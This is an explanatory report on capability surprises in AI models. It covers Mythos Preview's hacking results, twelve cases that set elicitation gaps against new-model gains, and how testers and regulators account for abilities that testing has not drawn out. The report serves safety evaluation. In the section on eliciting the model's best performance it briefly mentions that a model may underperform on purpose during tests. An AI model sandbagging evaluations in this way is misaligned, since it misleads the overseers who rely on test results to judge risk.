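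Searches for previously unknown flaws avoid this benefit of hindsight. Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, described some such searches on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. He built an open-source scaffold in which one agent directs specialised agents and keeps a journal of what they have tried. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scaffold identified the old OpenBSD flaw but didn't prove it by running the code. Provos had to steer Opus 4.6 by hand to get that proof.

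Provos then improved the scaffold and ran it on current software, where it found previously unreported flaws in four widely used projects. In one, an open-weight model, GLM 5.1, found an 18-year-old bug without his guidance. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. Provos has withheld the projects' names while their maintainers prepare fixes, so his claims are as hard to check as Anthropic's. He also found that a smaller model could not run the workflow, and he accepts that a scaffold needs a model of some minimum quality to work.

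Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic similarly say that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Before Mythos Preview, they had sent Firefox's developers 112 of Opus 4.6's reports, all of which described real flaws. But given the same number of runs, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-severity crashes in the open-source projects as Opus 4.6 did.

Results from Anthropic's partners are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review of the public evidence, reports that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI says earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for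 transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Several AI scanners had already checked that code, so there may have been little left to find.

A later Semgrep benchmark, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, tested models on flaws that let one user of a website reach another user's data. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations by the share of known flaws it found, and a previous-generation Claude model found 69% more. The ranking may exaggerate Mythos's weakness, because Semgrep judged it by a different method and ran it in a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw at once.

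The evidence on searching a codebase supports both explanations, with considerable support for elicitation. Older models could find serious unknown flaws when someone organised the search well. Mythos Preview needed less help, and Epoch AI thinks its main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. To settle how much better it was, someone would need to test old and new models on the same unexamined code, in the same good scaffold, with equal budgets, and count the false alarms. Nobody has published that experiment.

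### Building an exploit

The Firefox test measures this ability separately from the ability to find flaws, because the models started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found. The increase from 2 successes to 181 is the strongest evidence in this case that some of the capability came with the new model.

Opus 4.6 did succeed twice in "several hundred" attempts. If that means 300, its success rate was about 0.7%, and another 300 independent attempts at that rate would have an 87% chance of producing at least one exploit. But the two successes may have come from unusually easy flaws, in which case more attempts at the others would have achieved nothing. Carlini and colleagues also mention that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview did it alone.

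None of the replications tested whether a better scaffold could close this gap. AISLE asked its models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible plans, but it gave them no tools and ran nothing. Fort acknowledges that this doesn't show an open model finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. Vidoc did not attempt Anthropic's full exploit. Provos tried to get a model to build an exploit for a flaw he had found, but it declined partway through, so the attempt doesn't show whether it could have finished.

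Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released at about the same time, was two or three months ahead.

By the summer, better methods had not given every capable model the ability to develop exploits. A joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3, a model due for open-weight release in late July, was significantly worse at developing exploits than the most recent leading models.

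Mythos Preview also had limits. Carlini and colleagues report that it found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. It did write exploits that someone who already had an account on the machine could use. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that XBOW, a company that tests clients' defences with AI, called the model extremely powerful for auditing source code but less so for validating exploits.

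Of the three tasks, this is the one where most of the improvement came from the new model. A better scaffold or more human help might have produced more than two exploits from Opus 4.6, perhaps many more. But it would have had to raise the success rate about ninetyfold to match what Mythos Preview did with a simple scaffold.

### The 32-step network attack

An intruder usually needs more than one exploit. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones", mentioned earlier, involves about 20 machines and takes 32 steps from first access to full control. AISI plants the weaknesses, so the simulation tests whether a model can carry out a long attack more than whether it can discover new kinds of flaw. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms.

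AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares ten runs of each model, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 times. Those three completions could be luck. If they had fallen at random among the 20 runs, all three would have gone to Mythos Preview about 11% of the time. The newer checkpoint finished 6 of its 10 runs, and the same comparison with Opus 4.6 gives about 0.5%, so luck is a much less likely explanation for that result.

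No model has finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded failures for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 and missed the most alarming difference between them. But a large token budget was not enough without the newer model, since Opus 4.6 failed even with 100 million tokens. This is the kind of interaction described earlier.

The difference between the two checkpoints also explains part of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that the early checkpoint was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received the stronger one. People who said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were often citing accurate results for the early checkpoint.

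By July an open-weight developer had caught up with Opus 4.6 on this range. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

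## Which source has produced more recorded surprises

Both new models and better methods produced surprises in the Mythos Preview episode, but a single episode can't show which produces them more often. Determining that would take a large collection of cases, all classified by the same rule.

### A rule for counting

Four facts are enough to classify most cases: what people had measured or believed about the ability when the model was released, what somebody found later, how long the discovery took, and whether the weights had changed in the meantime. If the weights stayed the same and only the method was new, the case counts as an elicitation gap. If a new model showed the ability under roughly the old method, the surprise is attributed to the new model. If nobody is known to have looked for the ability before people came across it, the case counts as a coverage gap.

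As with Mythos Preview, "new model" is deliberately vaguer than "scale", because outsiders seldom know which stage of training produced a gain.

No public register of capability surprises seems to exist. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes the nearest equivalents, including a public database of AI incidents and an OECD monitor that gathers news headlines. These mostly collect individual incidents that outsiders submit, so a harmless new ability would be unlikely to appear in them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities after a system's release, but it doesn't attempt to count them.

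### Twelve cases

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues found a clear elicitation gap in text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Without worked examples, the model solved 17.7% of one set of arithmetic word problems. When they added "Let's think step by step" before the answer, the same model solved 78.7%. Its score on the harder GSM8K problems rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

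Some of the other gains came from fixing the format. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the added sentence raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But ending the ordinary prompt with "The answer is" instead gave 54.3% without step-by-step reasoning.

One gain that came with a new model was in OpenAI's hacking tests. In these capture-the-flag challenges, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

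GPT-3 surprised its developers both before and after release. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* cites a talk by Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI. Amodei said the company noticed during training that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python, but learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that it could also build websites in JavaScript.

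The table adds some cases discussed earlier and several more from the past few years. Times after release are approximate.

| Model and task | Earlier result or belief | Later result | Time after release | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, three-digit addition | Under 1% in small versions | 80% | Before release | New model |
| GPT-3, websites in JavaScript | No known test | Users built them | Unclear | Coverage gap |
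| PaLM, word meaning in context | GPT-3 no better than chance | Better than chance | Before release | New model |
| text-davinci-002, word problems | 17.7% | 78.7% | A few months | Elicitation gap |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, chess | "GPT cannot play chess" | About 1800 Elo | Same day | Coverage gap |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 5% | 100% with several attempts | 7 months | Elicitation gap |
| GPT-4o, grid puzzles | 5% | 43% | Under 6 months | Elicitation gap |
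| GPT-4o, hacking challenges | 26 of 85 | 79 of 85 | 7 months | Elicitation gap |
| o3, locating photographs | No known test | Often worked without landmarks | Days | Coverage gap |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, hacking challenges | 27% for GPT-5 | 76% | Around release | New model |
| Mythos Preview, browser exploits | 2 successes for Opus 4.6 | 181 successes | Before release | New model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, puzzle games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Under 4 months | Elicitation gap |

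The count is five elicitation gaps, four new-model cases and three coverage gaps. The cases are illustrative, and a different selection could easily reverse the order.

### Chess and photographs

The chess case could go in any of the three classes. OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023, and Slatton (2023) reported the same day that it played at around 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. He had previously announced that GPT could not play chess, but now thought this was true only of the models OpenAI had trained for conversation.

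On that explanation, related models may have had the ability all along, and conversational training had made it harder to elicit. Prompting clearly affected how well the models played. The forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* rated ChatGPT at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt, and its author later added a correction that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct reached 1800 to 2000. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) got good play by giving the model a record of the game in standard notation and having it predict the next move. The model solved only half as many chess puzzles when he reached the same positions through implausible sequences of moves.

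But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was also a new model, and its training may have made it better at chess. The table lists the case as a coverage gap because the ability was found on the first day and no published test had measured it. OpenAI may have known more than it published. Willison (2024) quotes a paper in which the company said GPT-4's training data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher.

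OpenAI's o3 prompted a craze for guessing where photographs had been taken. PC Gamer's *There's no need to overshare on social media* explains that the model could crop and enlarge parts of an image, read text in it, and search the web. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) found that he first had to switch off ChatGPT's memory, or the model would use clues from his earlier conversations. The ability could help someone find a stranger's home, but it was not entirely new. TechCrunch's *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) notes that people could already locate photos before o3 was released, so the new model and its tools brought wide attention to an existing risk.

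### When a new method did more than a new model

Two of the 2024 tests allow a more useful comparison than counting cases, because each includes both an old model with a better method and a newer model with a simple method.

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that links a few example pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 5% with a plain prompt. Ryan Greenblatt raised the score to 43% by having the model write many short programs for each puzzle (2,048, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*), testing them on the example grids, and having the model repair the most promising ones. The newer o1-preview scored 18% with the plain prompt, a gain of 13 points over GPT-4o, compared with 38 points from Greenblatt's method.

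Jeremy Berman similarly raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 14% to 53.6%. He explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that Greenblatt's result had made him wonder whether leading models already had the intelligence to solve the puzzles.

These results don't show that they did. Chollet and colleagues point out that programs that search for solutions without a language model also scored in the 40% range with similar compute, so some of GPT-4o's gain came from the search.

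The hacking comparison comes from *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges, and left out those their agents could not have solved, such as tasks that depended on missing web pages. In a basic agent that allowed ten commands, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 challenges and o1-preview solved 49. The researchers then gave GPT-4o more tools, a longer record of its actions, up to 30 turns and a prompt to write down its reasoning before each command. With five attempts at each challenge, it solved 79. Using o1-preview for the planning step added only two more.

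Extra attempts account for part of this gain, but not most. Using the basic agent, GPT-4o solved only 43 challenges even with ten attempts at each.

The model may also have seen some of the answers in training. It occasionally submitted flags from unrelated challenges, and when Turtayev and colleagues told it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) notes that a test that checks only the flag doesn't show how the agent got it. Removing all nine challenges from the better agent's total and none from the basic agent's would still leave at least 70 against 26. Those nine may not be the only contaminated challenges, but Turtayev and colleagues believe the improvement is genuine.

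In both tests, better methods improved GPT-4o's results more than switching to a newer model alone did. The Firefox test of Mythos Preview seems to point the other way, but it doesn't allow the same comparison because it didn't include a better method for the older model.

### What the developers had tested

Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI tested its hacking ability on 172 challenges, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). With ten attempts at each, the model completed 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk "Low".

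Of the cases in the table, Turtayev and colleagues' result comes closest to contradicting a developer's own release tests. OpenAI said the model failed partly because it printed large files that filled its context window. Turtayev and colleagues had the same problem and solved it by cutting long outputs to 3,500 characters, which suggests OpenAI could have raised the model's score with little effort. In a forum post titled *GPT-4o system card*, a critic also complained that the card didn't mention any fine-tuning in the risk tests.

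But the two groups used different challenges, and Turtayev and colleagues' set was probably easier. After the exclusions, their set contained only one challenge on exploiting compiled programs and two on attacking websites. OpenAI's rating also depended on whether the model could exploit real-world systems. A model that solves nearly every school-level exercise might still deserve a "Low" rating if it fails at professional ones. The later result shows that the test underestimated GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that OpenAI made the wrong decision about its release.

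OpenAI checked o3 against thresholds in the three areas that its *Preparedness Framework* then covered. None of these areas included working out where a photograph was taken, so even if OpenAI tested that ability elsewhere, the result would not have counted towards any of the thresholds.

Developers don't claim to know everything a model can do when they release it. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4.5 System Card* that it was still exploring the model's capabilities and looked forward to seeing uses it had not expected.

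Widely used public benchmarks would not have filled these gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in six of them by the abilities they test. It found 31 questions on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none on AI research or on evading human oversight. Developers have their own tests for some of these abilities, but outsiders who rely on public benchmarks have little chance of noticing a dangerous one.

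### Why the public record is skewed

The public can change how it uses a released model, but it can't train a new one of the same size. Under the counting rule, nearly everything users discover about an existing model therefore counts as either an elicitation gap or a coverage gap.

Developers usually see a new model's abilities first, so the public may learn of a large jump from a routine line in a launch document. For example, OpenAI's o1 completed 46% of high-school-level hacking challenges and 13% of university-level ones, while GPT-4o completed 19% and 0%. The newer model had 12 attempts at each challenge and GPT-4o had ten, which probably made little difference. Outsiders seldom list such a result as a surprise because the developer reported it in advance.

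Researchers also have more reason to publish a method that triples a score than one that does nothing. METR published its attempt to improve GPT-4's scaffold, which added 8 points, but a list of surprises would not include that result. Without a count of failed attempts, nobody can work out how often later elicitation produces a large gain.

Most recorded cases also involve harmless abilities. Seven of the 12 in the table concern arithmetic, language, games, puzzles or building websites. Of the four about hacking, two came from better methods and two from new models. Criminals who discover that a model can help them have good reason to keep quiet, so published cases may miss the discoveries that matter most. Because criminals generally use released models, their silence would hide elicitation gaps more than surprises from new models.

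### How weak tests make later results look surprising

An ability can seem to appear suddenly because the first people to test for it used an old model or a poor method. *Frontier Lag*, an audit Gringras and Salahshoor first posted in May 2026, looked for this problem in 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields including medicine, law, education and programming.

They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing. That is more than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models was growing by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common main model in papers published in early 2026.

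The 10.45-point gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave their test dates. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The gap would have been 3.83 points if they had assumed a full year, and 14.84 if they had assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the gap was 3.52 points. Under every assumption, the typical paper tested a model behind the leading one.

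A weak method makes the underestimate worse. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine independent settings, such as the prompt, tools and scaffold, each retaining 90% of a model's best performance. Together they retain 0.9^9, or about 39%. Real settings are not independent, and a good choice of one can make up for a poor choice of another, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Such a paper can make a later result look like a sudden leap, especially if its conclusion is about AI in general, as it was in roughly half of the abstracts. Turtayev and colleagues' headline comparison has a similar weakness, because it sets their best score of 95% against an earlier 29% from a different model, Google's Gemini 1.0. The fairer starting point is the 30% that GPT-4o scored in their basic agent.

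Poor reporting also makes it hard to apply the counting rule, which depends on knowing what changed between two results. Among full-text papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on. Among those that tested models able to use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model. They also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones. Their audit covers academic papers, not developers' release tests, so it helps explain why the public is so often surprised but doesn't measure how often a developer's safety verdict proves wrong.

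### Forecasts that were too low

Bengio and colleagues noted that AI has improved faster than many experts expected. Carlini, who lost to the chess-playing model, admitted that he had once doubted that language models could form an internal model of the world. Slatton first expected a bot built on GPT-4 to reach about 1000 Elo, but it failed completely. He then underestimated the next model he tried.

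Forecast errors seldom show which source caused them, because forecasters usually predict the best score anyone will report by a certain date, and both new models and new methods can raise that score.

AISI's estimates of progress in hacking are more informative. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded them while the token limit stayed the same, so the error should be attributed mainly to the new models. OpenAI also changed its internal planning because its models' hacking scores rose from 27% to 76% in three months, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and it warned that future models might reach its "High" risk level.

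### The count under each meaning of surprise

The 12 cases give different answers depending on what counts as a surprise:

| Meaning of surprise | Elicitation gap | New model | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability exceeded what people expected or had measured | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| The developer knew before the public | 1, doubtful | 4 | 0 known |
| The ability contradicted the developer's own release tests | 1, doubtful | 0 | 0 |

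On the broadest meaning, elicitation gaps have a lead of one case, which is worthless as evidence because it depends on the selection.

New models have produced clearly more capabilities that developers knew about before the public than elicitation has. GPT-5.6 Sol is the doubtful elicitation case, because OpenAI was the first to diagnose its low puzzle scores, but customers already had the settings that raised them.

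The last row matters most for release decisions, and its only entry is GPT-4o's hacking score. New models have no entries, partly by definition and partly because the developer had not missed the ability in its own tests in any of the four cases. Including abilities that matter for safety but fell outside the release thresholds would add one coverage gap, o3's skill at working out where photographs were taken. Neither the GPT-4o case nor the o3 case shows that the developer would have withheld the model if it had known.

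## How testers can allow for abilities they have not drawn out

OpenAI could probably have raised GPT-4o's hacking score before release just by truncating long outputs. More effort before release can close gaps like this one, but no developer can be sure of having closed them all. Testers therefore have to judge how much effort is enough, and developers have to allow for abilities the testers missed.

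### Whose effort the testers have to match

Testers can't try every method, so they start by choosing the most capable people they want to guard against, such as lone criminals or state-backed hackers. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains how this choice can turn a test result into an upper limit on risk, even though a score is normally only a lower limit on what a model can do. The argument has four steps:

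1. The developer chooses a harm and a way to measure it.
2. It builds a test task that resembles the harmful one or consists of its easier parts.
3. A test team stands in for the attackers and tries to get the model to succeed.
4. If the team gets at least as much out of the model as any attacker could, attackers should do no better on the test task. The developer uses this limit to estimate the real risk.

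In the notation used earlier, let e_T be the team's effort and e_i the effort of person i among those the developer is worried about. The fourth step requires

P(m, e_T) ≥ P(m, e_i) for every i.

The team doesn't have to reach P*(m), the best possible score.

Nobody can check the inequality directly, so the developer has to compare the two sides' labour and skill. In Redwood Research's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds that attackers differ in subject knowledge and access to computing power. A team that excels at building scaffolds but has no virologist might get less out of a model than a virologist using an ordinary chat window.

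Matching stronger attackers costs more. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a set of commitments for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI). Its rules on protecting models from theft describe one possible attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. At AISI's average cost of about $10 for a long hacking attempt, €1 million would buy roughly 100,000 attempts, though such a group would presumably spend much of the money on people. Testers who make five or ten attempts at each task can't assume they have matched such a group.

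Releasing a model's weights weakens the argument. Anyone can then download and alter the model, so the test team is competing with the whole research community, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a substitute for that community. Most researchers mean no harm, but attackers can use whatever they publish. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test using newly published methods and tighten its safeguards if the score has risen. With released weights, a repeat test would still reveal the problem, but the developer couldn't take the model back. Before release, the developer can fine-tune the model for harmful tasks to see how dangerous it could become, but this covers only the methods known at the time.

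Even for a closed model, the limit applies only to tasks like those in the test. The Code therefore also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour they did not expect. A model may underperform on purpose, which weakens any conclusion that it lacks an ability.

### Getting closer to the model's best performance

Once they have chosen an opponent, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Bowen and colleagues argue that if this version shows no dangerous ability, the model may be safe to release even with weak safeguards. But the developer must guard the version that doesn't refuse closely, since it would help anyone who stole it.

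The special version may also still refuse some requests. Bowen and colleagues report that some models in Meta's hacking tests persistently refused requests, although Meta described them as running "without guardrails". Redwood Research warns that even a model trained only to be helpful might avoid dangerous tasks, and suggests that training it on some of these tasks would probably solve the problem. Testers can publish the refusal rate so that readers don't mistake refusals for inability.

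Next, testers can fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test. The computing power usually costs little compared with the original training, but people with rare skills may have to write the examples. Testers have to keep the training tasks separate from the test tasks, or the model may repeat memorised answers. A high score after fine-tuning may overstate the danger from attackers who can't fine-tune the model themselves, though this errs on the side of caution.

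Fine-tuning on examples written by people can also hold a model back because, as Redwood Research points out, AI agents don't work the way people do. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. A model fine-tuned to imitate those people might check less often and do worse. Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own way of working, but only on tasks where testers can reliably score each attempt.

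Testers should then raise the token budget until extra tokens stop helping, since AISI's hacking results show how much a low limit can understate an agent's abilities. They can work out the results for smaller budgets from the records of longer runs, as AISI did, instead of doing separate runs for each budget. But this may underestimate performance at small budgets if the agents don't know their limit, as in METR's GPT-4 experiment, because an agent that knows its limit might plan its work better.

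Each doubling costs more, and the score may still be rising when the money runs out, as it was in AISI's hacking tests. The final score is then a poor estimate of the most the model can do. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, but a better scaffold may make it rise again.

Publishing the whole curve takes almost no effort and helps readers judge how an attacker with a larger budget might do. Readers also need to know which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts they allowed, what tools, scaffold and fine-tuning they tried, and how they counted a success. The AI Security Institute has its researchers record failed methods too, so that colleagues don't repeat them. But a prompt or scaffold that worked for testers may also work for attackers, so a developer may want to publish the test conditions and give the rest to a regulator in confidence.

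Under the Code of Practice, developers send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. If refusals or software faults spoiled 20% of the runs, five samples would include at least one spoiled run about 67% of the time, but only about 23% of the time if 5% were spoiled.

Independent testers may think of methods that the developer's staff overlooked, and they have less to gain from a low score. But they need time and access. The Code gives 20 business days as an adequate minimum for most tests, and it calls for access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings. A developer may do without outside testers if the model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed as safe, or if an early search found nobody qualified. In the second case, it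 must take the added uncertainty into account.

Outside testers can also get lower scores from a model than its developer does, as happened when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with its Standard harness. When two teams get different scores on the same tasks, the developer should base its safety decision on the higher one, provided it is valid, because the lower score shows only that one team did not find the better method.

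### Testing again when methods improve

All of these steps measure what people can get a model to do with current methods. Redwood Research therefore suggests dividing a model's time in use into shorter periods. For each period, the developer makes a cautious assumption about the methods people will have and tests the model on that basis, then repeats the test as methods change. This works only while the model stays securely on the developer's servers, because the developer can then respond if a later test gives a worse result.

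The computing costs are modest, as AISI's hacking tests showed. Staff time is a bigger problem, because someone has to follow new research, rebuild scaffolds and check the results. A company has to do this for every older model it still offers, and the same people may also be testing new models during training.

A company that retests only when it hears of a better method may overlook many small improvements that add up to a large one, so it also needs a fixed date for the next test. Even then, attackers may use a new technique for months before testers hear of it.

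### Leaving a safety buffer

To allow for gains between tests, developers can leave the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues and METR recommend. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and expects better methods to add 15 points before the next test. The developer should then apply safeguards at 35%, because a model that scores 36% now could reach 51% by the next test.

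If D is the danger level and G the expected gain, the safeguards apply from

T = D − G.

This assumes that the testers found everything the model could do with existing methods. If they may have missed M points, the trigger should be D − G − M. If M is 5 points, the trigger falls from 35% to 30%.

More frequent tests allow a smaller buffer. If the 15 points build up evenly over six months, a developer that tests every three months needs to allow for only 7.5 points, and can wait until a model scores 42.5%. A developer that releases the weights can't shrink its buffer this way, because it can't add safeguards to other people's copies. Its buffer has to cover every later gain that anyone might make with the model.

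Buffers also cause false alarms. Some models that score between 35% and 50% would never have become dangerous, and the safeguards on them will block some legitimate work. A company that wants to avoid this has a reason to choose a low value for G.

A developer can also leave a safety margin by setting a low pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. A model that succeeded in 10% of its attempts at half the tasks, and never at the others, would meet the threshold with an average success rate of 5%.

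OpenAI's handling of Astra had a similar effect without a numerical buffer. In early August 2026, when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating for hacking, OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI published its definite conclusion more than three weeks later, in *Path to Astra*. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on how readily a company's staff admit doubt.

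### How large the buffer should be

Nobody can predict with much confidence how much a model will gain before the next test. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, scores rose 8 points with METR's own scaffold work and 25 points with OpenAI's post-training. A gain of 8 points would put the trigger in the example at 42%, and a gain of 25 would put it at 25%. The larger figure may be more relevant if the developer plans to keep training the model before the next test. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

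Two researchers, Eli and Joel, tried to forecast such gains as part of work on risk assessment at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. They extended the analysis by Davidson and colleagues to estimate how the compute-equivalent gain from post-training enhancements grows over time. They said their results were very rough and involved a lot of guesswork. They concluded that better forecasts would need new experiments, particularly on how well different enhancements combine and how much they improve performance on tests of dangerous abilities.

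The way enhancements combine can greatly change the trigger score. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points to the hacking score, and three new enhancements are each worth a fivefold increase. If using all three is no better than using one, the gain is 15 × log₁₀ 5, or about 10.5 points. If their effects multiply, they are worth a 125-fold increase, or about 31.5 points. Subtracting the gain from a danger level of 50% puts the trigger at 39.5% in the first case and 18.5% in the second.

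Davidson and colleagues suggest studying whether the total improvement from enhancements has a ceiling, however many someone applies. With a reliable estimate of that ceiling, developers would know the largest buffer they could need.

The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments may help with forecasting, since what experts can get models to do with great effort now may indicate what models will do more easily later. Forecasting this way could take few resources, but it would miss gains from methods that nobody has invented yet.

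Developers can at least publish their estimate of G and compare it with the gains people later achieve. If better methods added 20 points in the last period, developers need a good reason to allow only 15 for the next.

### What the EU and the companies require

The Code of Practice sets out detailed requirements for elicitation. Developers can follow it or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

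Developers that sign the Code agree to match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and to test with scaffolds and tools like those they expect people to use with the model. So a developer whose products keep a model's reasoning between steps could not rely on a test that discards it.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. Developers should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but developers have to explain it to the AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

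A developer has to reassess a model if it has good reason to think that this case has become much weaker. Such reasons include further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old result. The developer must finish the new assessment before offering a changed version.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities have not changed. The Code defines capabilities loosely enough that a developer might claim this exception for a model with the same weights, even if users had found better ways to draw out its abilities. The Code is stricter about the quality of the tests. It defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so copying a competitor's procedure may not be enough. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025)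 provides a template, based mainly on the Code, that any developer may copy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is less specific. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and plans to combine tests that need few resources with less frequent, more rigorous ones. It adds that the framework doesn't give details of these tests. OpenAI lists several further areas of risk in which it is still developing its elicitation techniques. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was looking to revise the framework.

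Anthropic's current policy requires risk reports on a regular schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a better method, but a report does not necessarily include a new round of tests.

Companies also differ in how much they disclose about the tests they have run. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from a nonprofit that works on AI risks, compared what eight developers had reported:

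| Model | Attempts and computing power | Tools and scaffolds | Version without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits for hacking; five attempts at virology tasks | Reported for hacking and weapons tests | Reported for weapons tests |
| GPT-5 | 12 attempts at hacking challenges | Tools reported for hacking; scaffolds used, but tests not specified | Used, but tests not specified |
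| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests | Reported for hacking and AI research | Not listed |
| Llama 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Outsiders have no basis for assuming that the last five developers made an effort, though the blanks don't prove that they made none. Even a brief disclosure can be useful. For its AI research tests, Google reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each set totals about 32 hours, so readers can see that Google tried splitting a similar amount of time in two ways.

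Such details matter most when a company concludes that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three models in that family as High risk for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons. Better elicitation would change those ratings only if it showed that a model had reached Critical. OpenAI also concluded that none of the three had reached High for AI self-improvement, and that conclusion depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the models' abilities.

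## Responding to abilities found after release in closed and open-weight models

Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% on a set of hacking tasks as dangerous, and releases a model that scores 30%. Four months later, a researcher publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score to 55%. The developer's options depend mainly on whether it has released the weights.

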